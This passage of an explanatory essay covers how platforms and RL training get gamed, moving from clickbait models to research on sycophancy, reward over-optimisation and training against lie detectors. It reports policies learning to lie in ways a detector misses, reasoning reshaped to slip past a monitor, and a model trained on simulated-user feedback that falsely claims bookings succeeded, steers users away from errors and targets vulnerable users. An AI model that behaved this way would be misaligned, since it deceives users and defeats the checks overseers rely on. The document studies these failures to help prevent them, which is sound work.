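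Immorlica and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibrium, where no publisher can gain by changing its strategy alone. Publishers randomise in this equilibrium because a rival could narrowly outdo any post it could predict. Some posts have a lot of both gaming and quality, and others have little of either. When all users have the same tolerance and gaming costs the publisher something, a post with more gaming never has lower quality. With several kinds of user, this holds among posts that target the same kind, but not necessarily across the whole feed. A carefully reported investigation under a lurid headline fits the pattern, since the headline gets it a place in the feed and the reporting keeps readers from leaving.

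To check the prediction, Immorlica and colleagues used an existing survey in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets in their personalised and chronological Twitter feeds. Readers' ratings of how angry each author seemed, from 0 to 4, served as a proxy for gaming, and the number of favourites (likes) as a proxy for quality. The rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if they always rose together and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.13 in the personalised feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For non-political tweets it was 0.05 and 0.004 respectively, and the last figure was not statistically significant.

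Favourites are a doubtful measure of quality because they are a form of engagement. If anger attracts favourites, the same correlation would appear even if angry authors put no extra work into their tweets. Immorlica and colleagues also found positive correlations for many other emotions, including pleasant ones, which suggests that emotional tweets of any kind get more favourites. The survey is consistent with their model but does little to test it.

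### When costlier gaming lowers quality

Their most surprising result, proved for users who all have the same tolerance, is that the average quality of what users consume falls as gaming gets more costly. A publisher will not spend more than 1, the value of being shown. If gaming is free, the whole budget can go into quality, and the strongest possible post has q = 1 and g = 2. If γ is 0.5, the publisher still needs gaming to compete but has to spend part of the budget on it, so the strongest possible post has q = 1/3 and g = 4/3. With two publishers, the average quality of the post the user sees drops from 0.67 when gaming is free to 0.14 when γ is 0.5.

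Immorlica and colleagues infer that a platform might improve quality by publishing its ranking metric, so that publishers need not spend effort working out how to game it. But quality in this model differs from user benefit. When gaming is free, publishers add it until the user's benefit is zero. When γ is 0.5, some posts contain less gaming than users would tolerate, and the average benefit in the two-publisher example rises to about 0.08, so users see lower quality but are slightly better off. Both figures are far below 1, the benefit these users would get if the platform chose posts at random and publishers therefore had no reason to game.

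The argument for low gaming costs also weakens when users differ. Publishers may then each target one kind of user, so they have less to gain and less reason to invest. Immorlica and colleagues constructed cases with N kinds of user in which gaming costs nothing, yet ranking by engagement yields an average quality of at most 1/N, compared with 2/3 when ranking by quality.

This does not imply that demoting clickbait backfires, because the platform in the model has no classifier and ranks posts by raw engagement. A successful demotion reduces what publishers earn from gaming rather than raising its cost, γ. If the platform could rank by quality alone, publishers in the model would not game at all. The result is more worrying if a demotion only makes publishers spend more on disguise, because they could have spent that money on reporting.

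### A platform that learns from clicks

A real platform has to learn which posts are good while publishers are trying to mislead it. Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues (2023), in *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation*, study a version of this problem that they call the strategic click-bandit. In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the machines are publishers. Each one's item has a fixed value μ to people who click on it, and the publisher chooses the click rate s by making the headline more or less enticing. Publishers want as many clicks as possible. The platform also wants clicks, but it loses if a headline promises much more or less than the item delivers. One formula for its benefit is

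sμ − λ(s − μ)²

With λ = 5, the best click rate for the platform is 1.1 times the item's value. For an item worth 0.8, the best click rate is 0.88, which gives the platform a benefit of 0.672. If the publisher exaggerates until everyone clicks, the benefit falls to 0.6.

Suppose the platform knows the true value of every item and always shows the best one. The best publisher keeps its place whatever it writes, so it exaggerates as much as it can, and the platform loses 0.072 in every round. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that the total loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The platform could instead show the item that benefits it most once the headline is taken into account. The best publisher would then exaggerate only as much as it could without losing its place to the runner-up. But if the runner-up's item is worth 0.7, the runner-up can offer the platform at most 0.51,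 and the best publisher keeps its place even at a click rate of 1.

Their own algorithm, UCB-S, adds a screening rule. It uses the data so far to estimate a range for each publisher's click rate and another for its item's value. It favours items that might be the most valuable. When a publisher's click rate is clearly wrong for every plausible value of its item, the algorithm permanently stops showing that publisher's item. A publisher that sticks to the desired rate is very unlikely to be removed by mistake. With K publishers and T rounds, the platform's total loss grows roughly as √(KT), so a hundred times as many rounds mean about ten times the loss.

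Kleine Buening and colleagues then simulated four publishers that adjusted their click rates in small steps over 20 periods of 50,000 rounds each. Under a standard bandit algorithm, all four stayed close to a click rate of 1. Under UCB-S, the best publisher settled near the desired rate. The others exaggerated more, because UCB-S showed them less often and so had less data to detect it. UCB-S did worse than the standard algorithm at first, because it excluded all the publishers for exaggerating and then had to choose at random.

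Rewording alone does not evade the screening rule, just as it did not evade Facebook's 2014 signal, which detected readers who quickly returned after clicking. But the proof assumes that publishers cannot fake an item's value after the click. A slideshow could do this if the platform measured value by time spent. Permanent exclusion also does little to deter a spammer who can open a new account.

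### What publishers know and how they choose

In Hardt and colleagues' model, publishers see the classifier, whereas Meta keeps many of its signals secret. Secrecy matters because people can respond to a rule only if they can anticipate it, as *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) notes. But Hardt and colleagues argue that information leaks, and that outsiders can often work out a classifier from its decisions.

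*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested how much this knowledge helps in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and paid them if it guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers also paid participants to change particular habits, to measure how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and averages were easier than measures of variation. When participants learned how the app made its guesses, the performance of standard models fell by 23 percent on average. Models that accounted for how hard each habit was to fake lost only about 8 percent.

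Secrecy therefore gives a classifier some protection, at least until people work out the rule. Björkegren and colleagues describe keeping the rule secret and retraining it periodically as the "industry approach", which is close to what Facebook did. In their simulations, this approach could perform poorly and was sometimes slow to settle or never settled. Eilat and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Performative Recommendation*, model a similar cycle, in which publishers adapt to the last model the platform trained and the platform retrains on the adapted posts. This timing is more realistic than a single announcement, but the publishers still know how the current model would score any change. The platform may also lack information, and *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) covers one that sees only the altered posts and knows neither the originals nor what the changes cost.

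Even people who know the rule may respond to it badly. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) showed 100 people how much weight an admissions algorithm gave to items such as a résumé and an interview, then asked them to divide ten hours of preparation among the items. With two items, 21 of 27 people found the best division when the weights were similar, but only 5 of 24 did when the weights were unequal. With four items of unequal weight, 1 of 24 did. Most people spent too little time on the most important item.

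The task was hypothetical and took a few minutes, so it probably understates the skill of a publisher that sees traffic figures every day and has revenue at stake. Publishers' mistakes would not always help the platform either. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that a classifier can do worse against people who misjudge it than against people who game it perfectly, if enough deserving candidates fall short while undeserving ones overshoot. Similarly, a candid publisher that misunderstands the clickbait rules might lose reach that a spam page keeps.

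Publishers may not need to work out a best response. An editor who tries two headlines and keeps the one that reached more people will drift towards whatever the classifier allows. The simulated publishers in the click-bandit study adapted this way, without prior knowledge of the algorithm. Copying reduces the effort further. If one site in twenty happens to find a wording that passes, the other nineteen can copy it with almost no effort, and c drops below 3 even for publishers that could never have found the wording themselves.

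Widespread copying could also make evasion easier to detect, because if twenty sites use the same new phrase, the platform can add that phrase to its list. Publishers that each found their own way past the classifier would be harder to catch. It is still unclear whether real publishers mostly calculate or mostly copy. To find out, researchers would need newsrooms' records of the headlines they tested, along with the dates when the platform changed its classifier.

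## How training finds what the penalty model misses

Reinforcement learning shapes an assistant's responses much as headline testing shapes an editor's headlines, but with many thousands of scored attempts. If users like some form of sycophancy and the penalty model rarely flags it, responses of that form earn high rewards and become more common.

### One training step

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, write out one version of the training step, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and a judge gives each one a reward. The algorithm then works out how far each response lies above or below the group's average:

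advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit stops any single update from changing the policy too much.

Suppose the policy answers the houseplant question ten times. Three responses flatter openly, one leaves out the loss on each box, and six are candid. For each kind of response, the table gives invented values for approval and for the flag rate, which is how often the penalty model flags that kind. The penalty weight λ is 3, so the training reward is approval minus three times the flag rate.

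| Response | Share | Approval | Flag rate | Training reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open flattery | 30% | 2.0 | 90% | −0.70 | −1.51 |
| Subtle sycophancy | 10% | 1.6 | 10% | 1.30 | +1.04 |
| Candour | 60% | 1.0 | 2% | 0.94 | +0.58 |

The first update makes open flattery rarer and both candid and subtle responses more common, so it looks like a success. But candid responses become more common only because the openly flattering ones lower the average to 0.48. Once the openly flattering responses have disappeared, a typical group has one subtle response for every six candid ones, and its average is 0.99. A candid response still earns 0.94, which is now below average, so further updates make candid responses rarer.

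Dividing by the standard deviation speeds this up. The rewards in the new group are close together, so the same difference in reward produces a larger advantage. The subtle response still earns 1.30, but its advantage is now 2.45.

### Selection without intent

The update uses only the rewards, so it makes an omission that earned a high reward more likely, whatever the reason for the reward. The policy only has to leave out the loss now and then, so that an update can reinforce the omission. It doesn't need to represent the penalty model or aim to fool it.

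*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) calls a policy reward-seeking only to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about it. The paper notes that a model can consistently earn high rewards without representing reward at all. The two kinds of policy usually behave alike, so the test gives the model conflicting beliefs about what the developer wants and what the grader prefers. One could, for example, convince a model that the developer wants candour but that the grader has stopped penalising praise. A reward-seeking model would then begin to flatter openly, while a model with only a trained habit would go on omitting the loss.

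Some evidence suggests that ordinary sycophancy is closer to a habit. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compared a model's internal activations across several modes of sycophancy and found that its default pattern was substantially closer to conflict avoidance than to approval-seeking. This evidence is indirect because the modes have different internal representations but rely largely on overlapping circuitry. The paper recommends targeting whichever mode produces a response, since suppressing only the mode's surface expression would leave the mode in place.

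Wang and colleagues argue that training on harmless-looking shortcuts can teach a model to treat the evaluator as an object separate from the task, a strategy that carries over to other tasks. If they are right, selection could also turn a policy that finds omissions by chance into one that searches for them intentionally.

An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues shows how selection works when the reward never mentions sycophancy. They asked Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, to write grading rubrics for 20 values such as empathy and social harmony. Some rubrics rewarded agreement anyway. The supportiveness rubric, for instance, marked down responses that "challenge the user's position". For each value they also had a rubric that favoured the opposite. They then trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, against the rubrics and counted how often each copy failed to challenge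 a claim that needed correcting.

After 10 steps, the copies trained to favour the values failed 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when it was in the same direction for all 20 values. The effect is modest, a failure rate of 39.9 percent against 36.9 percent, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had chosen these values because they made an automated judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how strong this pressure is in commercial training, but it shows a small bias in a reward affecting behaviour more as training continues.

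### Where training settles

The KL penalty limits how far this process can go. With it, the developer maximises

average reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model

The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's responses, of the logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. The weight β sets how heavily training penalises moving away from the reference model, so a small β allows strong optimisation.

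At the best policy, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. This requires reward − β × log(new probability ÷ reference probability) to be the same for every response. Rearranging gives the KL-regularised optimum:

new probability ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1. Real training algorithms move toward this optimum but only approximate it.

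In the houseplant example, a subtle response gets 0.36 more reward than a candid one. The reference model writes one subtle response for every six candid ones, and training multiplies that ratio by exp(0.36/β). With β at 1, the multiplier is 1.4, so candid responses remain far more common. With β at 0.1, it is 37, and the trained model writes about six subtle responses for every candid one. The next table applies the formula to all three kinds of response, with figures rounded to whole percentages.

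| | Open flattery | Subtle sycophancy | Candour | All sycophancy | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 30% | 10% | 60% | 40% | 29% |
| β = 1 | 7% | 18% | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| β = 0.5 | 1% | 25% | 73% | 27% | 5% |
| β = 0.2 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| β = 0.1 | 0% | 86% | 14% | 86% | 9% |

Training reduces sycophancy from 40 to 25 percent when β is 1, but raises it to 86 percent, nearly all of it subtle, when β is 0.1. The share of responses the penalty model flags falls in both runs, from 29 percent to about 10 percent when β is 1 and 9 percent when β is 0.1, so a developer who watched only the flags would judge the two runs equally successful.

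The penalty still reduces sycophancy in both runs. If the developer trained on approval alone, sycophancy would rise to 62 percent with β at 1 and to nearly 100 percent with β at 0.1. The problem is the narrow gap between the flag rates for subtle sycophancy (10 percent) and candour (2 percent). Subtle sycophancy gets 0.6 more in approval, and with λ at 3 the penalty offsets only 0.24 of that. To give candour the higher reward, the developer would have to raise λ above 7.5 or build a penalty model that flags more than 22 percent of subtly sycophantic responses. The current model's 90 percent flag rate for open flattery doesn't affect this comparison. A higher λ also further reduces the reward for any candid response that the penalty model wrongly flags, such as deserved praise for a good plan.

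The example overstates how well the penalty model works in one respect, because it gives every openly flattering response the same average penalty. A real classifier may give the same wording the same verdict every time, so that it always flags nine flattering phrasings out of ten and always passes the tenth. The tenth phrasing then keeps its full reward of 2.0, which is more than any other response can get. If the other flag rates work the same way and β is 0.1, about 95 percent of the trained policy's responses will be open flattery in phrasings that the classifier passes, and the classifier will flag almost no responses.

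### When optimisation raises agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the same optimum to work out when training makes an assistant more sycophantic. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that endorse the belief and those that do not. Let p be the share of the reference model's responses that agree. Let A be the average of exp(reward/β) over the agreeing responses, C the same average over the others, and Z the average over all of them. Then

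change in agreement = p(1 − p)(A − C) ÷ Z

(Shapira and colleagues write β for the inverse of the quantity used here, so in their paper a larger β means stronger optimisation.)

Agreement rises exactly when A is greater than C. When optimisation is weak, exp(reward/β) is close to 1 + reward/β, so the comparison depends on which group has the higher average reward. When optimisation is strong, the responses with the highest rewards dominate each average, even if they are rare.

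The houseplant example shows how this can reverse the outcome. Sycophantic responses earn −0.2 on average, because most of them are open flattery, while candid ones earn 0.94. Weak optimisation therefore reduces sycophancy, with A at 1.3 and C at 2.6 when β = 1. Under stronger optimisation, at β = 0.1, A is about 110,600 and C about 12,100, because the few subtle responses now make up almost all of A. Sycophancy returns to its original 40 percent when β is about 0.26. A developer who tested a penalty in a gentle training run and then trained harder could pass this point without any warning from the flags.

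The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model almost always corrects the user. Training then has few agreeing responses to reinforce, so it should have little effect on the assistant.

Shapira and colleagues trace any reward for agreement back to people's comparisons of responses. Developers usually fit a reward model to these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the log-odds that people prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two rewards. If the formula fits people's choices, then across all pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response, the learned reward favours agreement on average exactly when the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing response are positive.

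Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower average learned reward than correction. Suppose that nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60 percent of the time, and the tenth wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 percent of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the learned reward slightly favours correction.

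Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. They took factual questions and added a misleading hint or challenge from the user. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat and says they think it can. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and the share was similar for reward models of about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The instructions may also have made the agreeing responses warmer or more assertive, and the researchers did not control for tone or length, so part of the difference in scores may be due to style.

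They then tested whether the sign of this difference predicts what optimisation does. They used best-of-N sampling, which draws N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. On prompts where the reward favoured agreement, sycophancy rose as N increased, and on the other prompts it fell. This supports the theory's main prediction, though best-of-N selects among responses without training the policy.

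Bhattacharjee and colleagues found similarly mixed results in three collections of human judgements. They measured how often the preferred response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices; 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena; and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which covers annotators in five countries. In all three, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was also often strongest where the user was right, so the data do not support the claim that people reward flattery everywhere.

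But the collections differ widely when agreement is wrong. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the figure was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because people who hold a misconception tend to prefer an answer that confirms it. Chatbot Arena's high figure fits this conjecture, since its voters are users of the site, but the three collections differ in too many other ways to show whether it is right.

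### The smallest penalty that would prevent the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. They require that training must not make the assistant agree with false beliefs more often than the reference model does. Among all policies that meet this condition, they look for the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that training would otherwise produce. The answer is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward of every agreeing response:

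penalty = β × log(A ÷ C), or zero if C is at least as large as A

In the houseplant example with β at 0.1, this comes to 0.22 on top of the existing penalty. If a perfect detector applied it to every sycophantic response, sycophancy would drop from 86 percent to the reference model's 40 percent. A small penalty is enough because it also applies to the subtle responses that the faulty detector mostly missed, even with a weight of 3.

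The guarantee covers only the increase in sycophancy caused by training, so whatever sycophancy the reference model already had remains. It also requires a separate penalty for each prompt, which would take a lot of computation. Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, but this limits agreement only on average, so agreement may still rise on some prompts.

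The detector is the harder requirement to meet, because it has to identify which prompts contain a false belief and which responses endorse it. Shapira and colleagues point out that people often convey a stance through selective framing, which makes soft endorsement hard to distinguish from neutrality. They warn that any practical detector will be noisy and that training against it risks exploiting its systematic errors. They did not test the correction, although other researchers have run experiments that train with a detector.

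### Measurements of reward over-optimisation

Researchers have been running experiments for longer on the broader problem of optimising too hard against an imperfect reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people, because collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive. The gold model labelled the better response in 100,000 pairs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised GPT-3 models against the proxies and tracked how the gold model scored the responses.

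The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-N: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

Here a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

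Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the decline was gentler. Larger policies did not over-optimise more, although the comparison covered only two sizes. A KL penalty worked like stopping the training early. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy, but Gao and colleagues found no measurable improvement in the gold score. They cautioned that this might depend on their training settings. In the houseplant example, changing β likewise moves the policy along a fixed path, on which sycophancy first falls and then rises.

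Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal failure, in which the policy starts producing responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. They thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and warned that the formulas might break down for models that could. Those were GPT-3 models with at most 6 billion parameters, so their judgement offers little reassurance about current assistants.

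Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later studied how much more data helps, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their simplified model, a developer has M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K. They proved that the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

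Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, varying the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 percent of the variation in the best gold score, log M explained 99.0 percent, and M itself explained 57.1 percent. Under either logarithmic rule, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million raises √log M by about 9 percent. If penalty models follow a similar rule, which they did not examine, labelling more examples of sycophancy would allow only a little more optimisation. Their experiments also selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool and did not train a policy.

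Removing the separate reward model does not avoid over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, and measured quality by GPT-4's judgements. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods well. Because policies can learn to gain reward by writing longer answers, the study also tested a correction for length. The correction did not reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse. A developer can measure length exactly, but a sycophancy penalty relies on a classifier that makes mistakes.

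## Experiments that train against a detector

The fullest experiment on training against a detector concerns lies, which are easier to verify than flattery. In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) simulated a developer that gives its raters a lie detector, then measured whether the trained policy became honest or learned to lie undetected.

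### A lie detector in the labelling

The scheme has two kinds of rater. Cheap raters prefer a lie to the truth unless someone points out the lie, while expensive raters recognise and reject every lie. The developer cannot afford to send every response to the expensive raters, so it sends them only those the detector flags. Lies the detector misses go to the cheap raters, who reward them.

Cundy and Gleave used AI models to write about 65,000 examples, each with some background facts, a question, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, an assistant in a phone app has a log of the app recommending inappropriate content to underage users. The chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer counted as deceptive only if the background facts directly contradicted it.

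Cundy and Gleave trained the detector on 5 percent of the examples. It is a logistic regression on the activations of a Llama model, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes an answer. They always took these activations from the original model, not from the policy being trained, so a policy could evade the detector only by changing its text.

An uncaught lie was worth 2 points, the truth 1 point and a caught lie −1. Cundy and Gleave used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn these values into simulated choices between the two answers. Under this formula, an uncaught lie is chosen over the truth about 73 percent of the time and a caught lie 12 percent, although Cundy and Gleave give the second figure as 5 percent.

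Cundy and Gleave then trained policies on these choices in two ways. DPO (direct preference optimisation) is off-policy and adjusts the model to favour the chosen answer in each fixed pair. GRPO is on-policy and samples new answers from the model in groups of eight, which were scored by a reward model trained on the same pairs. They used the detector only to label the pairs, so neither algorithm received the detector's score for a newly written answer.

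GPT-4o judged whether the trained policy's answers were deceptive, and its judgments matched human labels 91 percent of the time. Because GPT-4o was not used in training, a policy that had only learned to evade the detector would not automatically be judged honest.

### Lies that pass

If the detector's true positive rate is t, a lie earns −1 with probability t and 2 otherwise, for an average of 2 − 3t. The truth earns 1, so lying earns less on average whenever t is above one third. At a true positive rate of 70 percent, the average lie earns −0.1, so a policy that could not tell which lies would escape detection should stop lying.

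The GRPO policies kept lying even when the detector's true positive rate was well above one third. When that rate fell below roughly 70 to 75 percent, they gave deceptive answers to more than 85 percent of the test questions. Cundy and Gleave put the threshold nearer 60 percent in an appendix, so its exact value is uncertain. On a sample of 100 prompts, a policy trained with a detector that had a 57 percent true positive rate lied in 93 percent of its answers, while one trained with a 95 percent detector lied in 8 percent. Before this training, the original Llama model lied in about 22 percent of its answers, typically when the background described the assistant as compromised or when the lie was trivial.

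The detector missed nearly all the lies told by the 57 percent policy, so its true positive rate on them was close to zero. Its true positive rate on the dataset's lies did not predict this. The same thing happened in the houseplant example, where the classifier always passed one flattering phrasing in ten.

Many of the policy's lies still had detector scores well above those of truthful answers, though just below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught them but produced more false positives. One likely reason is that the labels recorded only whether the detector had caught a lie, so the policy gained nothing by lowering a lie's score further once it passed.

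### Why fresh answers matter

DPO policies lied in less than 25 percent of their answers at realistic true positive rates, and their deception rose gradually as the detector got worse. Cundy and Gleave attribute the contrast with GRPO mainly to exploration, since GRPO is an on-policy algorithm that tries new answers and learns how each one scores.

Suppose GRPO samples eight answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives seven truthful answers a score of 1 and one lie that the detector misses a score of 2. The group's average is 1.125 and its standard deviation is 0.33, so the lie's advantage is +2.65 and each truthful answer's is −0.38. If the detector had caught the lie, its advantage would have been −2.65. The algorithm therefore directly compares lies that are missed with lies that are caught, on the same question, and the next batch contains more of those that are missed. Further updates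 can select among variations on them.

DPO trains only on the two answers in each pair of the dataset. When the detector catches 70 percent of lies, the simulated raters choose the lie in about 30 percent of pairs. DPO can learn from this that raters sometimes prefer lies. To learn which lies get past the detector, it would have to find what the successful lies have in common across thousands of unrelated pairs, without testing a guess. Cundy and Gleave suggest that DPO may be largely unable to do this. The policy trained with an 82 percent detector lied in 15 percent of its answers, close to the 23 percent of pairs in which the raters chose the lie.

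DPO therefore does not make a policy honest by itself. With a poor enough detector, most of the preferred answers in the data would be lies, and DPO would train the policy to lie. Off-policy algorithms such as DPO also usually do worse than on-policy ones when the two are compared. GRPO and DPO differ in more than whether they train on new answers, since GRPO relies on a separate reward model. Cundy and Gleave did not test a version of DPO that collects new answers during training, so they did not isolate the effect of exploration.

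### What kept on-policy training honest

Models trained with GRPO stayed honest when the detector was accurate, even though an undetected lie still earned 2 points and the truth only 1. Out of 60,000 lies, a detector with a true positive rate of 95 percent leaves the reward model only 3,000 uncaught lies to learn from, compared with 18,000 at 70 percent. Cundy and Gleave think that with so few examples, the reward model fails to learn what distinguishes them.

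To test this, they trained a second reward model on the exact point values instead of the noisy choices, as a stand-in for a more capable one. The switch to lying came at a true positive rate of about 75 percent instead of 60, so a developer with a better reward model would need a better detector. As the true positive rate fell from 88 to 70 percent, the share of uncaught lies that this reward model recognised as uncaught rose from about 35 to about 55 percent, and deception rose from around 25 to around 90 percent. Cundy and Gleave doubt that the change in recognition alone explains so large a jump. One possible reason a small change could matter so much is that, at the KL-regularised optimum with their default β of 0.1, an extra 0.2 points of reward multiplies an answer's odds by about seven.

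The KL penalty was the other safeguard. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, deception fell towards zero as Cundy and Gleave raised β, the weight on the penalty. When β was below 0.05, about 90 percent of answers were undetected lies, and the text deteriorated. With a detector that caught 91 percent of lies, β made much less difference. The penalty helped because it kept the policy close to a reference model that was mostly honest, so the penalty would be less useful against a fault the reference model already has. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of recent reasoning models use lower and lower values of β.

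The detector caught about 68 percent of lies when it flagged 0.1 percent of truthful answers, 91 percent when it flagged 1 percent, and more than 99 percent only when it flagged over 10 percent. In the main experiment these false positives only cost money, because the expensive raters cleared the truthful answers.

Cundy and Gleave tried a cheaper scheme in which every flagged answer counted as bad without human review, which is closer to how a penalty model normally works. With 60,000 lies, a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent, it would save 48,600 expensive labels. The results were similar to the main scheme's until the true positive rate passed 90 percent, when deception began to increase again. They suspect that the wrongly flagged truthful answers gave the reward model extra information about the detector. These results are preliminary, and at 95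 percent, one policy with an unusually high lying rate accounts for part of the increase.

Penalising a model's written reasoning can have a similar result. In earlier work that Cundy and Gleave cite, the reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor.

### How far the lie result carries over

These results all come from one dataset. Its raters followed a fixed formula, whereas real raters notice some lies and miss others for reasons that a policy could learn to exploit. The detector's training examples also came from the same collection as the questions it was later used on, which probably raised its measured accuracy. Cundy and Gleave expect detection rates, exploration and the KL penalty to matter on other data too, but not necessarily at the same thresholds.

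Cundy and Gleave trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size, though deception was low at all three sizes when the detector caught more than 90 percent of lies. Larger models may help both detection and evasion. The detector became slightly more accurate as model size increased, including on a 70-billion-parameter model that they did not train further, but they expect a larger reward model to need fewer examples to learn which lies get past the detector.

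The experiment's most serious limit for sycophancy is its narrow definition of deception. An answer that praises the houseplant business and leaves out the $34 contradicts nothing in the user's message, so it would not have counted as deceptive. Omissions are harder to detect than direct contradictions, so it may be hard to build a sycophancy detector that reaches the 90 percent at which GRPO training produced an honest policy. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to evade a detector under these conditions, but not how often sycophancy penalties produce evasion.

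### Filtering feedback from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied behaviour closer to sycophancy. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and event bookings, advice about risky choices, and political questions. Another language model played the users and rated each response from 1 to 10.

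In each round, the current model held new conversations. Williams and colleagues treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down, then updated the model with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), which learns from individual good and bad examples. Like DPO, KTO can train on a fixed set of responses, but Williams and colleagues used new ones every round, so the training was on-policy in the sense relevant to exploration.

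Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging harmful habits in the therapy conversations and agreeing with extreme political views. When only 2 percent of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their background and behaved appropriately with the rest. In a variant where half of the users were vulnerable, the model could identify them from their favourite colour alone. Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, behaved similarly.

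Williams and colleagues then added a judge, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each update. They tried a general instruction, a longer set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. In another version, they used the conversations the judge rejected as negative examples, so the judge worked like a penalty. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best.

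The booking setting produced the clearest evasion. The booking tool always failed, and the simulated users gave poor ratings to an assistant that admitted this. Without a filter, the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. With the filter, it largely stopped making that claim and instead learned to steer users away from booking, so they still did not find out about the error. Williams and colleagues had shown the filter's judge the failed booking attempts and told it that hiding errors was an example of deception, but this did not help much.

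They found two reasons for the filter's weakness. In the booking and advice settings, it missed subtle steering, so many harmful conversations stayed in the training data. In the therapy and political settings, it removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases that remained. Those cases presumably rewarded a tendency, such as siding with the user, that became harmful when training strengthened it. A more accurate judge would help with the first problem, but for the second, the developer would also need to change what the permitted conversations reward.

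Williams and colleagues did not measure the filtered models' outcomes independently of the filter. GPT-4o-mini served as the filter and also scored most of the behaviours, so harm that it tends to overlook could get through the filter and be missed in the scores too. It apparently recognised the steering when scoring that behaviour specifically, even though it passed many such conversations when asked whether they were harmful.

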